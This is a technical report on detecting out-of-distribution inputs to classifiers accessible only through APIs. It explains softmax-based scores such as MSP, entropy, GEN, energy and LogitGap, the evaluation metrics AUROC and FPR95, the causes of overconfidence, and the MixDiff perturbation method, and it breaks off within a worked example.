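# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to models reached only through an API

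## Unfamiliar inputs, and what a user of a remote model can see

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of judging whether an input to a machine-learning model is of a kind the model was built to handle. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, which includes "bus" but not "train". Given a photograph of a train, the program returns "bus" with a high probability. It has no correct answer available, and nothing in its output marks the photograph as unusual.

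*Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), mentions two settings where the same failure does more harm than misclassifying a train. A diagnostic system may report a familiar disease when the patient has one that was missing from its training data, and a driving algorithm may keep control in a scene it cannot handle when it should hand over to a human.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder when the model runs on someone else's computers. Many companies offer their models only through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a request over the network and sends back a reply. Users then have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Many detectors need the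 weights or the activations, so these users can't run them.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

The word "distribution" comes from statistics, where training examples are treated as random draws from some source. A detector estimates whether a new input could plausibly have come from the same source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) define training inputs as coming from a distribution p, while other inputs may come from a distribution q that is "sufficiently different" from p. A good detector scores each input so that nearly all inputs from p fall below some threshold and nearly all inputs from q fall above it. They add that no score separates the two perfectly in practice.

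The definition doesn't specify how different an input must be to count as sufficiently different. A remote user has a more basic problem, which is that they cannot see p. Providers seldom publish their training data, and Jelenić and colleagues point out that even downloadable models often come without it. Lee and colleagues therefore use a standard that a user can apply, based on validation: problems arise when an input differs greatly from those on which someone has checked that the model performs well. An in-distribution (ID) input is of a kind for which the model was trained or validated. For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, this means an input that belongs to a class on the list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is not of this kind, and most of the research discussed below concerns inputs whose true class is missing from the list.

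Researchers call that last situation semantic shift. In the other main kind of shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. A pencil sketch of a bus is still a bus, though a classifier trained on photographs may never have processed a sketch. Researchers usually call this covariate shift when the inputs are images. Jelenić and colleagues, who work with text, use the term background shift, for example when a classifier that learned to tell praise from complaint in film reviews receives restaurant reviews. They found that their own detector worked better on background shift than on semantic shift, so a good result on one kind doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

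Writers do not always define OOD inputs consistently. Lu and colleagues first define them as inputs outside the training categories. Later, when comparing OOD detection with open-set recognition (recognizing new classes, usually within the same dataset), they widen the definition to any input unlike the training data, which includes familiar classes in an unfamiliar style as well as new classes. Comparing two detectors therefore requires checking which definition each test used.

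Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a classifier of road vehicles, a train is near-OOD because it is large and long and has rows of windows, like a bus, while a scanned tax form is far-OOD. The distance depends on the list of classes as much as on the picture, so the same train would be far-OOD for a classifier of dog breeds. There is no agreed line between near and far, so benchmark builders choose their own. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect.

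Whether an input is OOD is a separate question from whether the model's answer is wrong. If the classifier answers "bus" for the pencil sketch, the input is OOD in its appearance but the answer is right. If it answers "car" for an ordinary photograph of a bus taken from behind, with both classes on its list, the input is ID but the answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues treat finding errors of this second kind as a distinct task, misclassification detection. Under semantic shift, an OOD input does lead to a wrong answer, because a model that must pick from a list without the true class cannot pick correctly. A user who cares only about wrong answers would want to catch the train and the misread bus but let the sketch through, which is not quite what an OOD detector is designed to do.

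### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For each class it first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

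p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

z_k is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose the classes are bus, car and bicycle, and the train photograph produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. The three exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Two properties of the softmax formula limit what a remote user can learn from the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 100% over the listed classes, so "none of these" gets no share unless somebody has added it as a class. The 93.6% therefore compares "bus" with "car" and "bicycle" but doesn't show whether any of them fits. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1, because only the gaps between them count. If a model tends to produce lower logits for every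 class on unfamiliar inputs, a user who sees only probabilities cannot observe it.

Much of the work on black-box detection uses a classifier that needs no training on the classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and their captions, so that each picture and its caption have similar vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a bus". The text network converts each phrase into a vector, and the image network does the same for the photograph. The logit for a class is the similarity between the photograph's vector and the phrase's vector, multiplied by a constant, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The user can change the classes by typing a new list. Lee and colleagues used this method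 in their image experiments, with a version of CLIP named ViT-B/32 that they did not tune on any ID images.

For a model like this, whether an input is OOD depends on the user's list of classes. CLIP has almost certainly processed many captioned pictures of trains, so the train photograph is OOD only because "train" is not on the list, and adding it would make the photograph ID. Lu and colleagues refer to an "evolving definition of OOD" for large pre-trained models. A user can always add another class but cannot list everything that might turn up.

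### Levels of access

A detector can do more when the user can see more of the model's computation. The table lists levels of access from least to most, using the logits from the example above.

| What the user receives | For the train photograph | What it adds for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | "bus" | Whether the label changes when the user alters the input |
| The top few scores | bus 93.6%, car 4.7% | The height of the top probability |
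| All the probabilities | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | How the probability spreads over the whole list |
| The logits | 5, 2, 1 | The overall level of the raw scores |
| The embedding, a vector that represents the input inside the model | a long list of numbers | The distance to known ID inputs |
| The weights | the whole model | Activations, gradients and changes to the model itself |

Jelenić and colleagues sort detectors into three groups by what they require. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. White-box methods need the weights and knowledge of the architecture. Open-box methods also need training data or some role in the training. They object that researchers often compare methods across these groups as though the requirements were equal. They class detectors that measure distances between embeddings as open-box, because these need training examples to compare inputs with. Even if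 a provider returned embeddings, the user would still have to supply known examples for the comparison.

Detectors in the black-box group do not all need the same outputs from the model. Jelenić and colleagues include the energy score in this group, but it combines all the logits into one number, so a user who receives only probabilities cannot compute it. Lee and colleagues separate the two cases, testing one setting in which the API returns logits and a stricter one in which it returns only probabilities. They knew of no existing method that improves a basic score in the stricter setting. They note that clipping a model's activations requires access to the activations, and that adjusting an input along the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each part of the input) requires access to the parameters.

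They also rule out temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax to flatten or sharpen the probabilities, but the full list of probabilities is enough to do this, provided the API does not round the small ones away. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer as dividing the logits by T, because the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities do not reveal, cancels out. With T = 2, both methods reduce the 93.6% for "bus" to 73.6%. If the API returns only the top few scores, the calculation is no longer exact.

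At every level of access, users can send altered copies of an input to see how the output changes. MixDiff, a detector proposed by Lee and colleagues, relies on this. It alters the doubtful input and a known in-distribution input in the same way and compares the two responses.

### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

A chat model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe that the company has since archived, describes how developers could ask the API for the logarithm of each output token's probability, and the same for up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. A log probability of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. Someone who asked the model to name a class in one word could read off the top few scores, though some of the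 probability may go to words outside the class list.

OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, no longer offers log probabilities, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). The reason is a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they set the effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have a "none" option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that log probabilities still work on those three when a developer switches reasoning off. Terra's default is "medium", so a developer has to choose between reasoning and log probabilities.

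The restriction predates GPT-6. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error that GPT-5 series models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Switching reasoning off did not always help. In January 2026, a developer who wanted log probabilities as a confidence signal for class labels reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list came back empty when the request also required the answer in a fixed format. This is one user's experience with older models, but an OOD detector would use the scores in the same way.

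Google's Gemini models had a similar gap, at least through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. According to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, log probabilities did not yet work there. The reply does not concern Gemini's own interface.

Meanwhile, some companies have started to sell the scores in a different sort of product. OpenAI released its Decisions API in public beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, running on GPT-6 Luna. A developer sends text or images and questions about them, and receives typed answers instead of prose. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes three types of answer. A "predicate" is the probability that a statement holds, for instance 0.9 that a product in a photograph shows visible damage. A "choice" is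 one option from a list the developer wrote. A "score" places the input on a scale, using the probabilities of the scale's levels. TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare sell models for the same job.

A "choice" question about a photograph classifies the image against a list, much as CLIP does, and the list has the same weakness. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, gives the example of a customer's complaint about a double charge. The model assigns it to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence value of 0.93, and the developer's program compares the result with a threshold to decide whether a person should look at it. For messages that fit no department, OpenAI advises developers to add a fallback option such as "other".

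Adding an "other" option is sensible and easy, and it gives the model a suitable label for the train. But the same model has to assign that label, and if it gives "bus" a high probability, "other" will get a low one, like the remaining classes. The option therefore helps only with inputs that the model can already recognize as unusual.

Providers most likely withhold scores because scores reveal more about a model than a label does and so make it easier to copy. One forum user, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, also suspects that scores would expose things OpenAI prefers not to show, though this is the user's guess, not the company's account. Developers who build on Astra get only text. They can get some probabilities if they accept a smaller model or use the Decisions API, but none of these options provides raw logits.

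### How researchers measure a detector

A detector gives each input an OOD score. In this report, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. To test a detector, researchers run it on one set of inputs known to be ID and another known to be OOD, and see how well the scores separate the two sets. Almost every paper includes two measures of this separation.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, four ID inputs might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD score of 0.25 is above two of the ID scores, 0.5 is above three, and 0.7 and 0.9 are above all four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives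 an AUROC of 81%.

AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less informative for someone who has to run one. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of negatives that raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the positives. If the OOD inputs are the positives, the detector has to catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.25. Two of the four ID inputs, at 0.3 and 0.6, lie above that threshold, so the detector has an FPR95 of 50% despite its respectable-looking AUROC.

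A high false positive rate can make a detector useless where OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% catches 95 of them but also flags 4,950 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so roughly one alarm in 53 is real. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so neither reflects this problem.

Papers also differ on which class counts as positive. Some treat OOD inputs as positive, as above. Others treat ID inputs as positive, set the threshold so that 95% of them pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. The second convention is practical because a user can set the threshold from ID examples alone, without collecting OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions as long as the scores are reversed along with the classes. Reversing only one would change the correct 81% in the example to 19%.

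FPR95, by contrast, can change with the choice of positives. In the toy case both conventions happen to give 50%. If the OOD score of 0.5 is raised to 0.65, the first convention still gives 50% but the second gives 25%, because only the OOD input at 0.25 now passes as ordinary. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same positives.

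## Scores computed from a single output, and overconfidence

The simplest black-box detectors send an input to the model once and turn the output into a single number, called a base score. They all rely on the expectation that one class will stand out from the rest for a familiar input but not for an unfamiliar one. In most papers a high score means ID, so the formulas below reverse the sign where necessary.

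### The main base scores

In the formulas, z_1 is the largest logit, z_2 the second largest and so on down to z_K, and p_1 to p_K are the corresponding probabilities.

The oldest and most common base OOD score is 1 − p_1, where p_1 is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided, so it gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the same value.

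Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how widely the probability is spread over all K classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has the same share. It separates the two outputs above, with 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second (using natural logarithms).

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy that reacts much more strongly to small departures from certainty:

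GEN = Σ p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ, summed over the M most likely classes

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and M to a tenth of the classes. Training usually pushes a classifier towards giving the correct class a probability of one and the others zero, so a small probability on other classes may be a sign of an unfamiliar input. When a class's probability rises from zero to 0.001, its term adds only 0.007 to ordinary entropy but 0.5 to GEN. This sensitivity is a problem with a thousand classes, because hundreds of tiny, mostly random probabilities can swamp the sum, so they leave out the least probable classes.

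Two scores use the logits directly. MaxLogit is −z_1, the largest logit with its sign reversed. The energy score is −log Σ exp(z_k), which behaves like a smooth version of MaxLogit that takes every class into account. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) gives the energy score in this form, where high energy indicates an OOD input.

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the usual score for CLIP. It divides the logits by a temperature T, applies softmax and takes the top probability, so it is MSP with a temperature. The OOD score is again one minus this probability.

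The most recent score of the group is LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define as the average distance from the largest logit to the ones below it:

LogitGap = [(z_1 − z_2) + (z_1 − z_3) + … + (z_1 − z_N)] / (N − 1)

A large gap indicates an ID input, so the OOD score is −LogitGap. As with GEN, the sum covers only the top N classes. Liang and colleagues designed the score after comparing typical logits for ID and OOD inputs. The ID data was ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, on which CLIP's largest logit averaged 30.8 and the others 17.3. For OOD photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the averages were 26.5 and 17.9.

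The table shows every score for the train photograph from the previous section, which has logits of 5, 2 and 1 for bus, car and bicycle. The next column shows the scores for logits of 1, −2 and −3, which give the same probabilities.

| OOD score | Logits 5, 2, 1 | Logits 1, −2, −3 | What the API must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.064 | 0.064 | The top probability |
| Entropy | 0.274 | 0.274 | All the probabilities |
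| GEN, M = 3 | 2.15 | 2.15 | The top M probabilities |
| MCM, T = 2 | 0.264 | 0.264 | All the probabilities |
| LogitGap, N = 3 | −3.5 | −3.5 | The top N probabilities |
| MaxLogit | −5 | −1 | The largest logit |
| Energy | −5.07 | −1.07 | All the logits |

Only the last two scores differ between the columns. If the API returns nothing but a label, the user cannot compute any of them.

MSP, MaxLogit and energy are closely related. Let z_1 be the largest logit and r = log Σ exp(z_k − z_1), which is near zero when the other logits are far below z_1 and grows as they approach it. The logarithm of the top probability is −r, and the energy score is −(z_1 + r). A larger r therefore makes an input look more OOD under MSP but, for the same z_1, more ID under energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out this difference in sign and finds that the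 best score depends on the model. MSP had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on Swin Transformer.

### Recovering logits from probabilities

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_k = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every class. A user who receives all the probabilities therefore knows all the logits up to one unknown constant, and can compute any score in which that constant cancels.

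The constant that separates log-probabilities from logits cancels in temperature scaling, so the calculation from the previous section works without logits. At T = 2, for example, the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) become about (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). Lee and colleagues rule out temperature scaling when only probabilities are available, and they leave MCM out of those experiments. But MCM can be computed from probabilities, and it was the strongest of the simple scores in their tests with logits.

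The constant cancels in LogitGap too, since z_1 − z_2 equals log(p_1/p_2). For the train photograph, log(0.936/0.047) is 3 and log(0.936/0.017) is 4, which average to the 3.5 in the table. A user without logits can therefore compute the same score from probabilities, although Liang and colleagues present the use of raw logits as an advantage over scores based on probabilities. MaxLogit and energy can't be computed from probabilities alone, because they depend on the overall level of the logits, which is the unknown constant.

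Temperature matters for detection because it can change the order of two inputs. If one output is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and another is (0.58, 0.41, 0.01), the first has the higher MSP. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, and the order reverses, because the higher temperature gives more weight to the number of competing classes. This example contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that such rescaling should leave the AUROC of MSP unchanged, which holds for two classes but not for three.

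These calculations assume that the API returns the probabilities in full, and rounding can make the results wrong. If the true probabilities are 0.9970, 0.0029 and 0.0001, an API that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. At T = 2 the correct top probability is 94%, but the rounded values still give 100%, and LogitGap becomes infinite. An API that returns logarithms mostly avoids this problem, because rounding barely changes the logarithm of a very small probability.

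Cutting the list to the top few classes also loses information. Suppose a user sees only 93.6% for "bus" and 4.7% for "car", with the remaining 1.7% hidden. At T = 2, the top probability is about 74% if that remainder belongs to one class, but about 39% if it is spread evenly over a hundred. MCM and entropy can therefore only be estimated. LogitGap and GEN are still exact if the API returns at least as many classes as they use, so five scores are enough for LogitGap with N = 5. Liang and colleagues found that LogitGap works best when N is between 20% and 50% of the classes, so N = 5 would suit a task with 10 to 25 classes.

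### How well the scores work

The next table gives the average AUROC of each score in four sets of tests. Liu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet with four OOD datasets, and their column averages the reported results for the six models. The other tests used CLIP. Liang and colleagues tested it on one group of OOD datasets chosen for new classes in ordinary-looking photographs, and on another group of far-OOD datasets. Lee and colleagues used small-image datasets with some classes held out as OOD.

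| OOD score | ImageNet classifiers (Liu and colleagues) | CLIP, new classes (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP, far-OOD (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP, small images (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.6% | – | – | 87.5% |
| Entropy | 83.1% | – | – | 89.1% |
| GEN | 85.7% | – | – | – |
| MCM | – | 77.2% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| LogitGap | – | 79.2% | 90.8% | – |
| MaxLogit | 81.9% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
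| Energy | 80.1% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 87.2% |

In every column, the best score needs only probabilities, and energy, which needs all the logits, comes last. On average, then, a user whose API doesn't return logits would have lost nothing in these tests. There were exceptions for individual models. For example, on a Vision Transformer, one of the six ImageNet classifiers, energy reached 94.9%, compared with 94.3% for GEN and 89.3% for MSP.

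Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found more evidence for using logits. They compared 22 scores on models trained on four image datasets, sorted the OOD data into near, middle and far groups, and identified the scores that were statistically tied for first in each setting. On convolutional networks (an older design for images), energy and MaxLogit were the most consistent top scores for near-OOD inputs. Scores that use internal features became stronger as the OOD data grew more distant. On fine-tuned transformers, feature-based scores were among the top scores at every distance.

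MSP and GEN performed best at misclassification detection, the separate task of finding wrong answers on ID inputs. A score that beats MSP at either OOD detection or misclassification detection may be worse than MSP at the other. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier work that found this trade-off in many OOD detectors. A user who wants to catch both the train and the misread bus may therefore do better with MSP than with some scores ranked above it in the table.

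LogitGap's advantage is also uneven. It beat MCM by about two points on the harder CLIP tests and by almost nothing on the far-OOD ones. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it scored 84.65% and MSP scored 84.62%. Its best result was on sound recordings, where its FPR95 was 17.5%, compared with 26.4% for MCM. Liang and colleagues also tested a variant that chooses N automatically, but it needs the model's internal features. It added only 0.2 points of AUROC on the harder CLIP tests, so an API user loses little by keeping N fixed.

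Liang and colleagues argue that LogitGap works better because softmax discards information about the size of the logits. Their example does little to support this. They construct two outputs with different logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), that both have a top probability of 0.70. The LogitGap values of the two outputs are also nearly equal, at 1.540 and 1.543.

Most of the gain on CLIP seems to come from leaving out unlikely classes. At a high temperature, the top probability is very nearly a constant plus a multiple of the average gap over all K classes, so MCM and an untruncated LogitGap rank inputs in almost the same order. Measured with nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes included, LogitGap's FPR95 on the three harder datasets was 79.7%, 75.9% and 81.0%, each within 0.1 percentage points of MCM's. The sound recordings are a counterexample, since applying the same cut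 to MCM there made it slightly worse.

Liang and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap's false-positive rate is never higher than MCM's if the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). For ImageNet, that means a temperature above 1,998, where the two scores would rank inputs almost identically anyway. The proof does not establish the theorem, because one step replaces each input's gap with the largest gap possible, which leaves an upper bound of 100% on LogitGap's false-positive rate. That bound holds for any detector, so the case for LogitGap rests on the experiments.

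None of these scores is close to reliable on difficult data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of ID inputs, for 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets. The average was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for MaxLogit, entropy and energy. On the harder CLIP tests, LogitGap let through 75% of OOD inputs.

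### What overconfidence means

In this report, a single prediction is overconfident when it assigns a high probability to a class the input does not belong to. For a detector, what counts as high depends on the threshold. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector wrongly accepts any OOD input whose top probability also passes the threshold.

A classifier is well calibrated if, across groups of predictions, its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% probability are correct. Researchers often call a model overconfident when its probabilities are too high on average, which is a different use of the word.

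A well-calibrated model can still be overconfident on particular inputs. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs "bus" with a probability of 90%, and 900 of them show buses. Its calibration is perfect, but the other 100 predictions are overconfident in the sense used here. Calibration is also usually measured on ID data. If the model also labels 1,000 photographs of trains "bus" with a probability of 90%, its accuracy on the combined set falls to 45%, but the result of a calibration test on ID photographs would not change.

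Poor calibration does not always harm OOD detection. A model might assign its top answer a probability of 60% on every ID input, while being right on 95% of them, and 40% on every OOD input. Its probabilities would be far too low for ID inputs, yet MSP would separate the two groups perfectly. Correcting a model's average confidence therefore may not improve OOD detection.

Overconfidence limits every score in this section. When the top probability is close to one, the other classes share little probability for entropy or GEN to measure. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly beat MSP on networks with the usual overconfident outputs, but that it did help on networks the study trained to be less certain.

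Overconfidence can be severe on ImageNet-O, a dataset of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes that its creators selected because classifiers label them with high confidence. When Liu and colleagues tested a convolutional network called BiT, MSP's AUROC was 88% on iNaturalist but 57% on ImageNet-O, not much better than guessing. GEN raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O to 66%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs also accepted 97% of the ImageNet-O photographs. With Swin, a newer network, the AUROC on ImageNet-O was 79% for MSP and 84% for GEN. These results cover image classifiers from 2023 and earlier, and ImageNet-O is harder than the inputs most users would send because of how its photographs were selected.

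### Why models become overconfident

Training usually rewards confidence, because the standard loss function, cross-entropy, shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches one. Every training input belongs to one of the listed classes, so the classifier is never penalized for being confident about an input that belongs to none of them. Its output on such inputs is a side effect of how it learned to separate the listed classes.

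Overconfidence can be extreme. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented images that people could not recognize but that networks labelled with high confidence. They constructed the images for this purpose, so the images show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

Hein and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in 2019 why networks built from ReLU units can be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If all the pixel values of a photograph are scaled up further and further, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. If one logit grows faster than the rest,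 its lead increases without limit, and softmax turns this into a probability approaching 100%.

In a simple case where the logits are proportional to the distance, the model becomes more confident as the input becomes less like the training data. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 10, 4 and 2 when the distance doubles, which raises the top probability from 93.6% to 99.7%. At three times the distance, it is 99.99%.

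The result has limits for an API user. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. CLIP's logits are also bounded, because it computes them from similarities between −1 and 1, so its overconfidence on a photograph of a train must have another cause.

This overconfidence probably comes from features that different classes share, such as the rows of windows on trains and buses. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may overweight one feature that resembles a listed class and answer confidently even though the rest of the input does not fit. If "train" is missing from the list, no better-matching class reduces the probability assigned to "bus". This explanation applies to ordinary near-OOD photographs, so it is more relevant to API users than the other two.

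Chance in training also affects these scores. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With standard cross-entropy, some training runs produced networks that labeled the house numbers with high confidence. Entropy's AUROC averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs that differed only in their random starting point. An API user can't choose which run the provider deploys, and a detector that worked on one version may work less well on the next.

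Fine-tuning may add to the problem. Liang and colleagues tested ID-Like, a method that adapts CLIP with a few labelled examples per class. Its average FPR95 on the harder ImageNet tests rose from 79% with one example per class to 84% with four. They suspect the extra training made the model overconfident, though they did not test this explanation separately.

### Repairs that need access to the model

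Several methods reduce overconfidence by changing the model's computation, then apply an ordinary base score to the new output.

- ReAct clips activations that exceed a threshold, so that a few unusually strong signals cannot dominate the logits.
- DICE makes the weights sparse, keeping only some of the connections that contribute to the output.
- ASH removes some of the activations according to their size and rescales others.

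An API user cannot apply any of these, since ReAct and ASH change the activations and DICE changes the weights. ReAct also needs ID data to choose its threshold. Lu and colleagues describe another repair, LogitNorm, as a training method that holds the overall size of the logits constant, so only someone who trains the model can use it. An API user also cannot run the original form of ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, because it needs gradients.

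Access to the model doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ReAct raised average AUROC on BiT from 77.4% for energy alone to 83.7%, but lowered it from 76.3% to 65.4% on a network called RepVGG. Lee and colleagues applied ASH to CLIP with entropy as the base score and got an average of 84.5%, compared with 89.1% for entropy alone. Methods designed around one kind of network can fail on another. *CORE* (2026) likewise found that feature-based scores differed most in performance between convolutional networks and transformers.

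The best methods with full access still clearly perform better on ImageNet classifiers. ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, averaged 90.5% over the six models that Liu and colleagues tested. GEN, the strongest score that used only probabilities, averaged 85.7%.

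## How the same perturbation is applied to a target and a reference input

Two photographs that produce the same output get the same base score, even if one shows a bus and the other a train. MixDiff collects more outputs by changing the input. The user blends the target photograph with other pictures, sends the blends to the model, and does the same with reference photographs known to show the predicted class. If the model's confidence falls further for the target than for the references, the target's out-of-distribution score goes up. Lee and colleagues expected this to help because the features behind a wrong answer should be easier to disturb than those behind a right one.

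### The steps

The photograph under test is the target input. The user also needs reference inputs, which are ID examples of each class on the list, and auxiliary inputs, which are the pictures to blend in. (Lee and colleagues call the reference inputs "oracle samples".)

The blending method, Mixup, takes a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel. With a weight λ of 0.75 on the first image, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first and 40 in the second becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The user can resize both images to the same dimensions, blend them on their own computer, and upload the result like any other picture.

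With M reference inputs per class, N auxiliary inputs and R different weights, the procedure is as follows.

1. Send the target to the model. Note the predicted class and compute the base score.
2. Fetch the M reference inputs of the predicted class.
3. Blend the target with each auxiliary input at each weight. Send these N × R blends to the model and compute the base score of each output.
4. Blend every reference input with the same auxiliary inputs at the same weights. For each pairing of an auxiliary input with a weight, average the M outputs and compute the base score of the average.
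5. For each pairing, subtract the references' score from the target's. The average of these N × R differences is the MixDiff score.
6. Multiply the MixDiff score by a constant γ and add it to the base score from step 1.

In symbols, x_t is the target, x_m is reference number m, a_i is auxiliary input number i and λ_r is weight number r. The function f gives the model's output and h gives the base score of an output:

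target score: s(i, r) = h( f(λ_r x_t + (1 − λ_r) a_i) )

reference score: s*(i, r) = h( (1/M) Σ_m f(λ_r x_m + (1 − λ_r) a_i) )

MixDiff = (1/NR) Σ_i Σ_r [ s(i, r) − s*(i, r) ]

final score = h(f(x_t)) + γ × MixDiff

The weights are evenly spaced between zero and one. With R = 3 they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and with R = 7 they run from 1/8 to 7/8, so some blends consist mostly of the auxiliary picture.

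Averaging the references' outputs before scoring them can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose two blended references give "bus" and "bicycle" probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Their top probabilities average 0.75, but the top probability of their average output, (0.55, 0.45), is lower because the references disagree. A real bus whose blends produce the same outputs as the references' blends can therefore have a negative MixDiff score, so zero is not a natural threshold.

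When the API returns logits, Lee and colleagues average the logits instead, even for scores that use probabilities. A user with all the probabilities can get the same result by averaging their logarithms and applying softmax. In the example, this gives a top probability of 0.57 rather than 0.55.

Lee and colleagues chose the settings on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with 20 random classes as ID and the rest as OOD. They tried 24 combinations, with M of 10 or 15, N of 9 or 14, R of 5 or 7, and γ of 0.5, 1 or 2. When the model returned logits, the best combination for every base score was M = 15, N = 14, R = 7 and γ = 2. These were the largest values they tried, so larger ones might have worked better. They then kept these settings for the other image datasets. A user could tune MixDiff similarly by removing some classes from their own list and treating examples of those classes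 as OOD.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model classifies images as bus, car or bicycle. It assigns "bus" a probability of 0.93 for both a photograph of a train and a photograph of a bus. The base score is minus the top probability, which ranks inputs exactly as 1 − p_1 does. Both photographs therefore start with a score of −0.93, and no threshold on that score can separate them.

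The user blends each photograph with one picture of a bicycle, at a weight of 0.5. The top probability falls to 0.40 for the train and 0.68 for the real bus. For the reference photographs of buses, blended with the same picture, the average output has a top probability of 0.70.

| | Train | Real bus |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| Target's score after blending | −0.40 | −0.68 |
| References' score after blending | −0.70 | −0.70 |
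| Difference | 0.30 | 0.02 |
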